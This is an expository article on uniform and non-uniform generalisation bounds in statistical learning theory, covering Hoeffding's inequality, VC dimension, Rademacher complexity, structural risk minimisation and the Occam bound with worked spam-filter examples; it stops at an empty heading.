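# Uniform and non-uniform generalisation bounds: VC bounds, PAC-Bayes bounds, and which of them a learning algorithm can reduce

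## Training error, true error and three kinds of guarantee

A generalisation bound is a mathematically guaranteed upper limit on how far a learned model's error rate on new data can exceed its error rate on its training data. Such bounds belong to statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule inferred from a finite sample will keep working outside that sample. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published the first general ones from 1968 onward. Their VC bounds add the same amount to the training error of every model the learner could have picked. PAC-Bayes bounds, which appeared in the late 1990s (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), add an amount that differs from model to model, so a learning algorithm can reduce it by picking a different model. Since 2017 researchers have trained modern neural networks to reduce this amount, and they disagree about whether the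 resulting bounds explain why large networks work as well as they do.

### Samples, hypotheses and errors

Suppose a learner builds a spam filter from a sample of n emails, each with a correct label. A hypothesis is a single prediction rule, such as a neural network with fixed weights, and the hypothesis class is the set of rules from which the learner chooses. The training error of a hypothesis is the share of the n examples that it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong, when that example comes from the same distribution as the sample. The distribution assigns a fixed but unknown probability to every possible pair of email and label. We can compute the training error from the sample, but we can't observe the true error. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error.

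The theory assumes that the n examples are independent draws from one distribution and that new examples come from that same distribution (Seldin, 2025, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*). If a language model is trained on The Wall Street Journal and then used on Twitter, the second assumption fails and the bounds no longer apply. Independence matters just as much. If a fair coin is flipped once and the result, recorded as 0 or 1, is copied n times, every entry has a mean of one half, but the average of the list is always 0 or 1, however large n is.

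Beyond this the theory usually assumes nothing about the source, which limits what it can promise. If the labels are pure noise, no learner can predict them. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, make the point in general terms: without assumptions about the data, no theorem can guarantee a small true error, but a theorem may still guarantee a small gap. Hence the usual shape of a bound:

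true error ≤ training error + complexity term

The training error can be measured on the sample, and the complexity term limits how far it can be from the true error. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (Viallard, Emonet and colleagues, 2024) describes this term as usually a function of the size of the training set and a measure of how prone the model is to overfitting, that is, to fitting chance features of the sample.

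No such inequality can hold with certainty, because a training sample can always be unrepresentative, just as a fair coin can land heads 1,000 times in a row. Every bound therefore comes with a confidence parameter, δ (delta), the maximum probability, over draws of the training data, that the bound fails.

### One hypothesis, fixed in advance

The simplest bound covers a single hypothesis that somebody chose without looking at the data. Score each example 1 if the hypothesis gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The scores are then n independent draws whose average is the training error and whose expected value is the true error, so the problem is the same as estimating the bias of a coin from n flips. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality for averages of this kind. In the present case, the probability that the training error falls below the true error by ε or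 more is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting that probability equal to δ and solving for ε gives the complexity term:

√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 0.012. A filter that misclassifies 3% of 10,000 emails therefore has a true error of at most 4.2%, with 95% confidence. Halving the term takes four times as much data, because n is under a square root. Increasing the confidence takes much less extra data, because δ enters only through a logarithm. Reducing the permitted failure probability from 0.05 to 0.0001 raises the term only from 0.012 to about 0.021.

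The true error of a fixed hypothesis is constant, and only the training error changes with the sample. Seldin therefore reads the inequality as saying that, in at least 95% of draws, the training error is no more than 0.012 below the true error.

The formula doesn't depend on how complicated the hypothesis is. A network with a billion weights gets the same 0.012 as a one-line rule, provided that its weights were chosen without using the 10,000 examples in the bound. A model trained on other data meets this condition, so the formula also works for a test set. But it doesn't help find a good hypothesis. *Is Learning Feasible?*, a Caltech lecture by Abu-Mostafa (2012), calls this use of Hoeffding's inequality "verification" rather than learning, because it tests one rule fairly but doesn't ensure that the rule will do well.

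### Choosing after seeing the data

A learning algorithm uses the sample to pick a hypothesis that does well on it, so the bound for a fixed hypothesis no longer applies. Suppose 1,000 people each write down random guesses for 20 flips of a fair coin. Each guesser is a hypothesis with a true error of exactly 50%. Of the 1,048,576 possible patterns of right and wrong guesses, 1,351 contain at most three errors, so each guesser has about a 0.13% chance of doing that well. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 does is 1 − (1 − 0.00129)^1000, or about 72%.

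The fixed-hypothesis bound gives a false limit for that lucky guesser. With n = 20 and δ = 0.05, the complexity term is 0.27 and the training error is at most 0.15, so the formula puts the true error at no more than 42%, although it is 50%. The formula gives a false limit whenever a guesser makes four errors or fewer. This happens 0.6% of the time for a guesser chosen in advance, well within the permitted 5%, but 99.7% of the time for the best of the 1,000.

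Abu-Mostafa used a similar example in which 1,000 fair coins are each tossed ten times, and the chance that some coin shows ten heads is about 63%. With a rich enough class, the failure does not depend on luck. Seldin imagines a university with 2n students and a learner that must predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd date. The class contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to the students, and the learner sees n of them. Some hypothesis always fits those n perfectly, but the learner can only guess for the students it hasn't seen, who make up at least half of the total. Its training error is therefore zero, while its expected true error is at least 25%.

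Vaishnavh Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), gives two explanations of why Hoeffding's inequality cannot be applied to a learned hypothesis as if it had been fixed in advance. The first is that any hypothesis has some bad samples, on which its training error falls far below its true error. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that these samples have a total probability of at most δ, but it doesn't identify them, and they can differ from one hypothesis to the next. A learner that chooses after seeing the sample might, on every draw, pick a hypothesis for which that sample is bad. The second explanation is that referring to "the hypothesis learned from this sample" requires holding the sample fixed. Nothing is then random, so the inequality, applied correctly, shows only that the training error is close to itself.

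Researchers still compute the formula on training data because nothing else is as simple. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (October 2026) does so in its simulations, but it treats the result as a diagnostic for comparing models and measures how often it holds.

### Where "for every hypothesis" stands

The repair consists of moving three words. Write train(h) and true(h) for the two error rates of a hypothesis h, and P for probability over draws of the sample. The fixed-hypothesis bound is:

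for every h: P[ true(h) ≤ train(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here "for every h" stands outside the brackets, so each hypothesis has its own unlucky samples. A learner that chooses after seeing the data needs the phrase inside:

P[ for every h: true(h) ≤ train(h) + C ] ≥ 1 − δ

This is a uniform bound. On all but a fraction δ of samples, it holds for every hypothesis in the class at once, with the same complexity term C. It therefore holds for whichever hypothesis the learner returns, however the learner chose it. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) describes a uniform bound as the simplest way to cover a hypothesis that depends on the data, but also warns that C has to be large enough for the worst hypothesis in the class. One hypothesis with a low training error and a high true error makes the bound pessimistic for all the others.

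For a finite class of M hypotheses, the proof is short. The union bound says that the probability of at least one of several failures is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If each hypothesis has a failure probability of at most δ/M, the total is therefore at most δ. Putting δ/M into Hoeffding's formula gives C = √( ln(M/δ) / (2n) ). With 10,000 examples, C is about 0.022 for a thousand hypotheses and 0.012 for a single one, a modest increase. For the coin guessers, with only 20 flips, C is 0.50, and the limit on the lucky guesser's true error becomes 65%. This limit is correct but not useful, because guessing is already known to give 50%. In the birthday example M is 2^(2n), so ln M grows in proportion to n, and C stays above 0.83 however many students there are. An infinite class needs another measure of its size, and the classic one is the VC dimension.

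Nothing in the union bound requires equal shares, however. Seldin treats δ as a budget that one may divide unevenly. Give each hypothesis a weight π(h), with weights that sum to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of π(h)δ. The total again stays within δ, and the result is a non-uniform bound:

P[ for every h: true(h) ≤ train(h) + C(h) ] ≥ 1 − δ

with C(h) = √( ln(1/(π(h)δ)) / (2n) ). It too holds for all hypotheses at once, but the complexity term now depends on the hypothesis. Suppose that one of the thousand hypotheses gets half of the budget and the other 999 share the rest. With 10,000 examples the complexity term is 0.0136 for the favourite and 0.0230 for each of the others, where equal shares gave everyone 0.0223. So favouring one hypothesis costs the rest very little, again because the budget enters through a logarithm. The one strict condition is that the weights must be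 in place before the sample arrives. Anyone who adjusts them afterwards to suit the hypothesis that did best is back with the lucky guesser.

The bound on the chosen hypothesis is tighter if the weights favour hypotheses that turn out to fit the data, and looser if they favour others. It is valid in both cases, so the weights need not express a belief about which hypotheses are true. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single hypotheses to probability distributions over them.

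### Two meanings of "uniform"

The word "uniform" has two meanings in the literature. A bound can be uniform because it holds for all hypotheses simultaneously, with "for every h" inside the probability brackets, or because its complexity term has the same value for every hypothesis. VC bounds are uniform in both senses, while PAC-Bayes bounds are uniform only in the first.

Authors use "uniform" in different ways. Nagarajan, in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, defines uniform convergence with a single term, then allows a more general version in which the term may depend on the hypothesis. He calls the PAC-Bayes bound a uniform convergence bound because it holds simultaneously for every distribution over hypotheses. Valle-Pérez and Louis call a bound uniform only if its value does not depend on the hypothesis, so any bound with a varying term is non-uniform. Amit, Moran and colleagues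 (2022), in *Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds*, also call PAC-Bayes bounds non-uniform, both because the complexity term depends on what the learner returns and because the bounds apply even to learning problems where no single limit on the gap holds for the whole class and shrinks to zero as the data grow.

The mathematics is the same under either name, but conclusions can seem to contradict each other. A theorem that "uniform convergence" fails for some network may or may not count against PAC-Bayes bounds, depending on how the term is defined. Calling a bound uniform only when its complexity term is constant is useful because it separates VC bounds from PAC-Bayes bounds, and whether the complexity term is constant determines whether a learner can reduce it.

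### Bounds on a procedure

Algorithm-dependent bounds cover only the hypothesis that a particular learning procedure returns, and their complexity term describes the procedure. Stability bounds, for example, guarantee a small gap if replacing any single training example barely changes the returned hypothesis's predictions. Other bounds use mutual information, which measures how much the returned hypothesis reveals about the sample. For error rates, the expected gap is at most √(I/(2n)), where I is the mutual information in nats and n is the number of training examples. Amit and colleagues point out that such information-theoretic bounds average over all the samples that might have occurred, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound gives a figure for the sample in hand. A learner with one data set therefore cannot lower a stability or mutual-information bound just by choosing a different hypothesis. The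 designer has to change the procedure, for instance by penalising large weights more heavily to make it more stable, or by adding noise during training so that the result reveals less about the data.

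## 1968 to 1989: one complexity term for a whole class

The union-bound term for a finite class, √( ln(M/δ) / (2n) ), depends on the number of hypotheses, M, only through its logarithm, so it can be small even when the class is enormous. For example, a linear spam filter multiplies each of nine measurements of an email, such as the number of links, by a weight, adds an offset, and calls the email spam if the total is positive. If a computer stores the nine weights and the offset in 32 bits each, the class has at most 2^320 filters, but with 10,000 emails and δ = 0.05 the term is only 0.11.

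That count depends more on the number format than on what the filters can do. With 64-bit numbers the term rises to 0.15, although the filters behave almost exactly as before. With real-valued weights, M is infinite and the formula gives no limit. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971) by counting labellings instead of hypotheses.

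### Shattering and the VC dimension

Two filters with slightly different weights usually give the same answers on all n emails in a sample, which gives them the same training error. A sample of n emails has at most 2^n possible sets of answers, or labellings, and many classes can produce only a small share of them. The growth function of a class is the largest number of different labellings it can produce on any n points.

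Threshold rules are the simplest case. Each email has a single score, and a rule calls the email spam if its score is at least some cut-off. There are infinitely many cut-offs, but the labelling changes only when the cut-off passes one of the scores. The growth function is therefore n + 1, which gives 10,001 labellings for 10,000 emails.

A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Threshold rules shatter a single point, since the cut-off can lie on either side of it. They can't shatter two, because no cut-off makes the lower score spam and the higher score legitimate, so their VC dimension is 1. Finding one shattered set of k points proves that a class's dimension is at least k, but proving that it is at most k requires showing that the class shatters no larger set.

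Linear classifiers with p measurements and an offset have VC dimension p + 1. Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, shows that it is at least p + 1 because these classifiers can produce every labelling of p + 1 points: the origin and the p points that have a 1 in one coordinate and 0 in the rest. For any choice of +1 and −1 labels, the proof sets each weight to the label of its own point and the offset to half the label of the origin. At the origin the output is just the offset, which has the right sign. At every other point the output is that point's weight plus the offset, and the weight determines the sign because it is twice as large in magnitude.

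The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* derives the upper limit from a theorem of Radon. Any p + 2 points in p dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the smallest convex shapes containing each group) overlap. A flat boundary that separated the groups would also separate their hulls, so no such boundary exists. In the plane, this means that straight lines cannot split four points in every possible way. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from all three, and if the four form a quadrilateral, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other.

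The spam filter with nine measurements therefore has d = 10, and it also has 10 adjustable numbers. The two values are not always equal. The same chapter describes a class with one adjustable number, ω, that labels a point t according to whether sin(ωt) is positive. The wave can oscillate fast enough to produce any labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points, so the VC dimension is infinite.

### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

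The VC dimension d limits the growth function at every sample size n. Up to n = d, the growth function is 2^n. Beyond that, it grows only polynomially in n, because the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits it to the number of ways of picking d or fewer points out of n. That number is at most (en/d)^d, where e is about 2.718. For the filter with d = 10 and 10,000 emails, the limit is about 2 × 10^34 labellings, out of about 10^3010 possible.

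Sutherland derives the lemma from the slightly stronger fact that, on any set of points, a class produces at most as many labellings as there are subsets it shatters, counting the empty set. The lemma follows because the class shatters no subset with more than d points. The proof of the stronger fact is by induction. If the class can give a point x either label, its hypotheses split into those that label x spam and those that don't. The two groups never produce the same labelling, so the class produces as many labellings as the two groups combined. By the induction hypothesis, each group produces at most as many labellings as it shatters subsets, and the whole class shatters all of those subsets too. If both groups shatter the same subset, the sum counts it twice, but the whole class then also shatters that subset with x added. Neither group shatters this larger subset, because each gives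 x only one label, so the sum has not already counted it and it makes up for the double count.

Several people reached this result separately. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had a draft of their theory in July 1966 and announced it in 1968. According to Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013), the announcement was limited to three pages, stated the combinatorial result without proof, and did not yet name the VC dimension. Its introduction already mentioned constructing learning algorithms, a popular subject at their Moscow institute. Their 1971 proof bounds the growth function by n^(d+1) + 1. Sauer reduced the exponent to d in 1972, after Paul Erdős had passed the question on to him. Sauer also told Bottou he had heard that Perles proved the lemma at the request of the logician Saharon Shelah.

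### Comparing two samples

The growth function can't simply replace M in the union bound, because two hypotheses that agree on all n training emails can still have very different true errors. The true error depends on emails outside the sample, and there may be infinitely many of those.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis got around this with a second sample of n emails, which exists only in the proof. Suppose the first sample is misleading, meaning that some hypothesis has a training error more than ε away from its true error. The second sample was not used to pick this hypothesis, so it works like a test set. If n is at least 2/ε², the hypothesis's error rate on the second sample is within ε/2 of its true error at least half the time. When it is, the hypothesis's error rates on the two samples differ by at least ε/2. The probability of a misleading first sample is therefore at most twice the probability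 that some hypothesis has error rates on the two samples that differ by at least ε/2.

The true error has now dropped out, and only 2n emails matter. On these the class can produce no more labellings than the growth function allows at 2n. Since all the emails come from the same distribution, shuffling them and dealing them at random into two halves changes no probabilities. Take one labelling, with its mistakes marked on the emails. The probability that a random deal spreads the mistakes unevenly enough for the error rates to differ by ε/2 is at most 2e^(−ε²n/8). The union bound over all labellings, together with the factor of two from the previous step, gives

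P[ some hypothesis has a gap larger than ε ] ≤ 4 × growth(2n) × e^(−ε²n/8)

If the VC dimension is finite, the growth function is eventually polynomial, so the exponential factor shrinks faster than the growth function increases, and the probability goes to zero as n increases. If the VC dimension is infinite, growth(2n) equals 2^(2n), which increases too fast for the exponential factor to offset, so the inequality gives no useful bound.

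### The bound in numbers

Later derivations improved the constants. In the form given by Mohri, in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, the VC bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h in the class satisfies

true(h) ≤ train(h) + √( 2d ln(en/d) / n ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

for n of at least d. The last term is Hoeffding's, the price of a single hypothesis fixed in advance. The middle term is the price of being free to choose from the class. The table compares this complexity term with the one that follows from the 1971 inequality, for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

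| VC dimension | Example | Complexity term, 1971 constants | Complexity term, later constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | threshold on one score | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 10 | linear filter, 9 measurements | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | linear filter, 999 measurements | 1.79 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | linear filter, 9,999 measurements | 3.68 | 1.43 |

A complexity term above 1 makes the bound vacuous, because no error rate exceeds 100%. With the later constants, the term reaches 1 at about d = 1,800. For a two-way choice such as spam filtering, a bound of 50% is no better than guessing, and the term alone reaches 0.5 at about d = 255, or roughly 40 examples per unit of VC dimension. Large neural networks are well past both thresholds, because their VC dimension usually exceeds the number of training examples.

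Some of this looseness comes from the proof and some is unavoidable. Mohri also gives a lower bound: for any learning algorithm and any class with d above 1, there is a distribution on which, with probability at least 1/64, the returned hypothesis is worse than the best one in the class by more than √(d/(320n)). With d = 1,000 and n = 10,000 this is about 0.018, far below the upper bound of 0.82. Both bounds depend on d/n in the same way, apart from a logarithm that a finer analysis removes. No proof or algorithm can improve on that dependence in the worst case, although the constants in the two bounds are far apart.

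### Learnability in the worst case

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, working separately from the Moscow tradition, defined what it means for a class to be learnable. His definition assumes that some rule in the class generates the labels. The class is learnable if some learner can, for any accuracy ε and failure probability δ, get the true error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, given a large enough sample. The same sample size must be enough for every rule in the class and every distribution of examples. Valiant also required the learner to run in a reasonable time. The "PAC" in PAC-Bayes refers to this definition.

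In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues connected the two lines of work in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* by proving that, leaving computing time aside, a class is learnable in this sense if and only if its VC dimension is finite. If the VC dimension d is finite, any learner that returns a hypothesis from the class with no training errors succeeds once n reaches the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε). With d = 10 and both ε and δ at 0.05, that is about 12,800 examples. Getting the complexity term of the general VC bound down to 0.05 takes about 96,000 examples, because that bound also covers hypotheses that make training errors, and its sample size grows roughly with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

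The lower bound follows from the same argument as the university birthday puzzle. If a class shatters 2n points, a learner that sees n labels has a true error of at least 25% when averaged over all labellings, so at least one labelling must give it an error that high. A class with infinite VC dimension shatters arbitrarily large sets, so this can happen at any sample size. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues showed in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that the number of examples any learner needs grows at least as fast as (ln(1/δ) + d)/ε. The VC dimension therefore determines how much data is sufficient and, up to a logarithmic factor, how much is necessary.

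Because the result is general, it can call for many more examples than necessary, even for easy problems. Blumer and colleagues give the example of a man of "medium build", with a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". On a chart of weight against height this is a rectangle, and rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4. A simple learner draws the smallest such rectangle around the men labelled "medium build". For this learner, one can prove directly that (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples suffice, which is 351 when ε and δ are both 0.05. The general formula gives about 5,100.

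Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, calls the "whatever distribution" requirement "an extremely worst-case kind of notion" and points out that an unlearnable class need not contain any single problem on which a learner fails forever, because the theorem allows a different bad distribution for every sample size. Valle-Pérez and Louis apply the same observation to learning curves, which plot error against the amount of data. On any one problem the error may fall much faster than the VC bound, because the bound has to cover the worst problem at each sample size, and the worst problem may change as the sample grows.

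### What the bound is for

The VC complexity term depends on the number of training examples but not on their content, so one can calculate it before collecting any data and use it to plan how much to collect. For a linear filter with 9 measurements, about 96,000 emails are enough to bring the term down to 0.05. With 999 measurements, it takes about 8.2 million. These figures hold for any source of email, any method of fitting the weights, and any filter in the class that the method might return.

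The bound also justifies empirical risk minimisation, that is, choosing the hypothesis with the lowest training error. Tang (2026), in *Machine Learning*, sets out the argument as a short chain. Let ĥ be the hypothesis with the lowest training error and h* the one with the lowest true error, which nobody can identify. Write C for the complexity term. Then

true(ĥ) ≤ train(ĥ) + C ≤ train(h*) + C ≤ true(h*) + 2C

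The first step is the uniform bound. The second holds because ĥ has the lowest training error in the class, so its training error is no higher than that of h*. The third uses the uniform bound in the opposite direction, so C must limit the gap both ways. But h* doesn't depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single hypothesis is enough for this last step, as Sutherland notes, and it gives a much smaller term. For the filter with d = 10 and 10,000 emails, the first step adds 0.14 and the last adds 0.012. With 90% confidence, the filter that fits the sample best has a true error within 0.15 of that of the best filter in the class.

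This guarantee compares ĥ only with other members of the class, so if every linear filter is poor, ĥ will be poor too. It also assumes that the learner can find ĥ, which is computationally hard for some classes.

### Why a uniform bound can't guide the choice further

Suppose a learner chooses the hypothesis h with the lowest upper bound on true error, train(h) + C. Since C is the same for every h, this is the hypothesis with the lowest training error, so minimising the bound is the same procedure as empirical risk minimisation.

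Suppose one filter from the class with 999 measurements puts weight on only five of them and misclassifies 3.0% of the 10,000 training emails, while another uses all 999 and misclassifies 2.9%. The VC bound's guaranteed limit is 85.5% for the first and 85.4% for the second, although many people would trust the first more. Ignoring measurements doesn't lower the limit, because the complexity term depends on what the whole class could do with them. Shrinking the weights doesn't lower it either. A learner that penalises large weights may well find a better filter, but this bound improves only if the training error falls.

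For a given δ, only more data or a smaller class reduces C, and the class must be fixed before the labels come in. With d = 1,000, going from 10,000 to a million emails lowers C from 0.82 to 0.13. Deciding in advance to use nine particular measurements out of the 999 lowers it from 0.82 to 0.14 with no extra emails. But the best filter using those nine may be much worse than the best using all of them, and the larger training error would then cancel the gain. Picking the nine after looking at the labels doesn't count as a smaller class, because the learner has then searched through every set of nine and the bound has to cover them all.

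### Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension does not depend on where the sample points lie, so it reflects the labellings that the class could produce on the least favourable points, even if the actual emails are nothing like those points. Around 2001, researchers including Koltchinskii and Panchenko developed bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which measures the richness of the class by how well it can fit random noise on the actual sample.

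To compute it, keep the n emails but replace their labels with the results of fair coin flips, σ₁ to σₙ, each +1 or −1. Then find the hypothesis that agrees best with these meaningless labels. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the average, over all coin flips, of the best agreement:

R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

where h(xᵢ) is the hypothesis's label for email i, also +1 or −1. This equals one minus twice the average error rate of the best fit. A class with only one hypothesis gets half the random labels wrong on average and has R = 0. A class that shatters the sample fits any labels perfectly and has R = 1. The resulting bound, in Mohri's version, again covers all hypotheses at once:

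true(h) ≤ train(h) + R + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With 10,000 emails and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.04. If the lowest error the class can reach on random labels averages 45%, R is 0.10 and the whole complexity term is 0.14.

The proof again uses two samples, and each coin flip decides whether an email swaps places with its counterpart in the second sample. Rademacher complexity also leads to the modern VC bound, because the average of R over samples is at most √(2 ln growth(n) / n), and the Sauer–Shelah lemma bounds growth(n) by (en/d)^d.

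Computing the complexity term from the actual emails can make it much smaller. Suppose a filter has 999 measurements, but 990 of them are zero for every email in the sample. Even if nobody knew in advance which measurements would be zero, the class behaves on that sample like one with nine measurements, so R is at most 0.13 and the complexity term is at most 0.17 instead of 0.82.

The maximum in the definition of R still runs over the whole class, so all its members share one value. Valle-Pérez and Louis therefore classify Rademacher bounds as data-dependent but uniform. R depends on the sample but not on which hypothesis is chosen from the class, so minimising the bound again comes down to minimising the training error. Calculating R is also computationally demanding, because each new set of coin flips requires another round of empirical risk minimisation.

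## 1974 to 1998: complexity terms that differ between hypotheses

A VC bound has the same complexity term for every spam filter in the designer's starting class, whether the filter uses five measurements or 999. To fix this, Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed in a 1974 book on pattern recognition that the designer divide the class into smaller ones before seeing any data, prove a VC bound for each, and give each hypothesis the lowest limit among the classes that contain it. They called the resulting learning rule structural risk minimisation ("risk" was their word for error).

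### Structural risk minimisation

With the 999 measurements in a fixed order, class k is the set of linear filters that use only the first k. The classes are nested, because a filter on the first five measurements is also a filter on the first six with zero weight on the sixth. Class k has VC dimension k + 1.

Each class has its own VC bound, but 999 bounds that may each fail 5% of the time don't add up to much of a guarantee. The designer therefore divides δ among the classes, just as the weighted union bound divides it among single hypotheses. If class k gets a weight w(k), and the weights sum to at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every filter h in every class k satisfies

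true(h) ≤ train(h) + √( 2d ln(en/d) / n ) + √( ln(1/(w(k)δ)) / (2n) )

where d = k + 1. If a filter belongs to several classes, its complexity term is the smallest that any of them gives. Structural risk minimisation picks the filter for which the right-hand side is lowest.

For the two filters trained on 10,000 emails, the VC bound limits the true error to 85.5% for the one with five measurements and 85.4% for the one with all 999. If the five measurements are the first five in the order and each of the 999 classes has a weight of 1/999, then with δ = 0.05 the limits become 15.3% for the small filter and 86.4% for the large one. Dividing δ into 999 parts raises the large filter's limit by one percentage point, while the small filter's limit falls by 70 points.

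The five useful measurements might be anywhere in the list. There are about 8.2 trillion ways to choose five out of 999, and the designer can make each one a separate class with an equal share of the 1/999. This raises the small filter's limit from 15.3% to 17.5%, but the learner can then use the labels to pick whichever five measurements work best. The bound still holds after this search because the designer gave every set of five its share of δ beforehand.

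The number of classes can even be infinite. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, uses the example of classifiers whose boundary is a polynomial curve. The VC dimension is finite for each degree but infinite for all degrees together, so no VC bound covers the whole collection. Structural risk minimisation covers it by giving each degree *d* a weight of 2^-*d*. At any given sample size, the learner can ignore all degrees above some point, because their complexity terms are too large for a good fit to offset.

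The chain of inequalities that justified empirical risk minimisation works here as well. Write C(h) for the complexity term of h, and let ĥ be the hypothesis that structural risk minimisation returns. If the bounds hold in both directions, then for every hypothesis h in every class

true(ĥ) ≤ true(h) + 2C(h)

This also applies to the best hypothesis, so if that hypothesis lies in a small class, the learner does almost as well. Sterkenburg notes that statisticians call this an oracle bound, because it can't be calculated in advance without knowing which class contains the best hypothesis. The learner can, however, calculate train(ĥ) + C(ĥ), the limit on the error of the hypothesis it chose.

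### The Occam bound

Taken to its extreme, the division puts every hypothesis in a class of its own. A class with one member has VC dimension 0, so the VC part of the complexity term disappears. What remains is the term that the weighted union bound gave earlier for a hypothesis with weight π(h):

C(h) = √( ( ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2n) )

The bound covers only countable classes, such as all computer programs or all networks with 32-bit weights, because every hypothesis must have a weight above zero.

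This is the Occam bound. The name goes back to the 1987 paper "Occam's Razor", in which Blumer and colleagues showed that a learner succeeds if it can find a sufficiently short rule that fits the data. To get weights from the lengths of rules, we write each rule as a string of bits, so that no rule's string is the beginning of another's. If we flip a fair coin repeatedly, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, until the result matches one of the strings, a particular string of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L). These probabilities can't sum to more than 1, so 2^(−L) is a permissible weight. Each extra bit adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the numerator of the complexity term.

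Suppose a learner has two candidate rules. Rule A has a 10-bit code and a training error of 12%. Rule B has a 200-bit code and a training error of 5%. The table gives the limits on their true errors for δ = 0.05.

| Rule | Training error | Occam bound, n = 1,000 | Equal weights over 2^200 rules, n = 1,000 | Occam bound, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 bits) | 12% | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
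| B (200 bits) | 5% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

With 1,000 examples, the complexity terms are 0.07 for A and 0.27 for B. This difference is larger than B's seven-percentage-point advantage in training error, so a learner that minimises the Occam bound picks A. If all 2^200 rules have equal weights, as in the finite-class bound, both terms are 0.27 and the learner picks B because it makes fewer training errors. If the training error rates stay the same as the sample grows, the Occam bound becomes lower for B at about 7,800 examples. With 100,000 examples, the terms are 0.007 for A and 0.027 for B.

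A has the better guarantee at n = 1,000, but it may still have the higher true error. B's true error could easily be 6%, but the bound can't rule out 30%, because so many rules have codes as long as B's that some of them would fit the sample by luck.

For rules without any training errors, Valle-Pérez and Louis give a tighter version. A rule with true error ε gets all n examples right with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). Setting this equal to π(h)δ and solving for ε gives

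true(h) ≤ ( ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / n

The limit has no square root, so it falls in proportion to 1/n. A 200-bit rule that fits 1,000 examples perfectly has a true error of at most 14%, whereas the general formula guarantees only that the error is at most 27%.

Valle-Pérez and Louis describe the choice of weights as a bet on which hypotheses the learner will return. They work out that ln(1/π(h)), averaged over the problems and samples the learner will meet, is smallest when each weight equals the probability that the learner returns that hypothesis. If the learner nearly always returns a hypothesis from some small part of the class, good weights make the bound about the same as it would be if the class contained only that part.

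A weakness of the Occam bound is that it ignores similarity between hypotheses, so two filters that disagree on one email in a million each need a separate share of the total probability. Structural risk minimisation avoids this by giving a single share to a whole class of similar filters, and PAC-Bayes bounds avoid it by working with distributions over hypotheses.

### Why a learner can lower its own complexity term

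The argument for bound minimisation has three steps.

1. The complexity term differs between hypotheses, so the learner can change it by choosing a different one.
2. The learner can compute the term for any hypothesis from what it has: the hypothesis itself, the sample, the weights and δ.
3. On all but a fraction δ of samples, the inequality holds for all hypotheses at once. It therefore holds for the hypothesis with the lowest value of train(h) + C(h), even though the learner used the sample to find it.

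So a learner can search the whole class for the hypothesis with the lowest bound and report that bound without correcting for the search.

A uniform bound such as the VC bound has the same complexity term for every hypothesis in the class, so a learning algorithm cannot reduce that term by choosing a different hypothesis, and minimising the bound is the same as empirical risk minimisation.

A fixed-hypothesis bound doesn't hold for all hypotheses at once, and letting its term vary between hypotheses wouldn't change that. Suppose a designer gives some hypotheses a failure probability of 0.05 and others 0.01. The terms now differ and are easy to compute, and each bound is correct for a hypothesis chosen in advance. But the failure probabilities of a thousand hypotheses may sum to 30, so a learner that searches for the lowest bound may pick a hypothesis that did well on the sample by luck. Requiring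 the failure probabilities to have a small sum makes the search safe.

The learner must also be able to compute the complexity term. The ideal term would be the generalisation gap itself, true(h) − train(h). It varies between hypotheses, and the inequality holds for all of them with certainty, but nobody can calculate it without knowing the true error.

In the blog post *The State of Tight Bounds*, the computer scientist John Langford concludes that any bound computed from training data implies a learning algorithm, namely "minimize the bound". A reader objected with the counterexample of a model that has one parameter, θ. Its error rate is certainly at most 1 + θ², and this limit is lowest at θ = 0, but nobody would set θ to zero for that reason. The example passes all three steps above because they ensure only that the reported limit is correct, and a correct limit can be useless. Langford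 replied that the bounds he had in mind, unlike this one, never exceed 1. Another complaint was that anyone can get a different bound by inserting a different set of weights. He answered that it is absurd to expect a sensible algorithm from arbitrary weights, but not absurd to expect one from good weights. So the case for minimising a bound rests partly on the weights, which are subject to a constraint.

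### The weights share a fixed total

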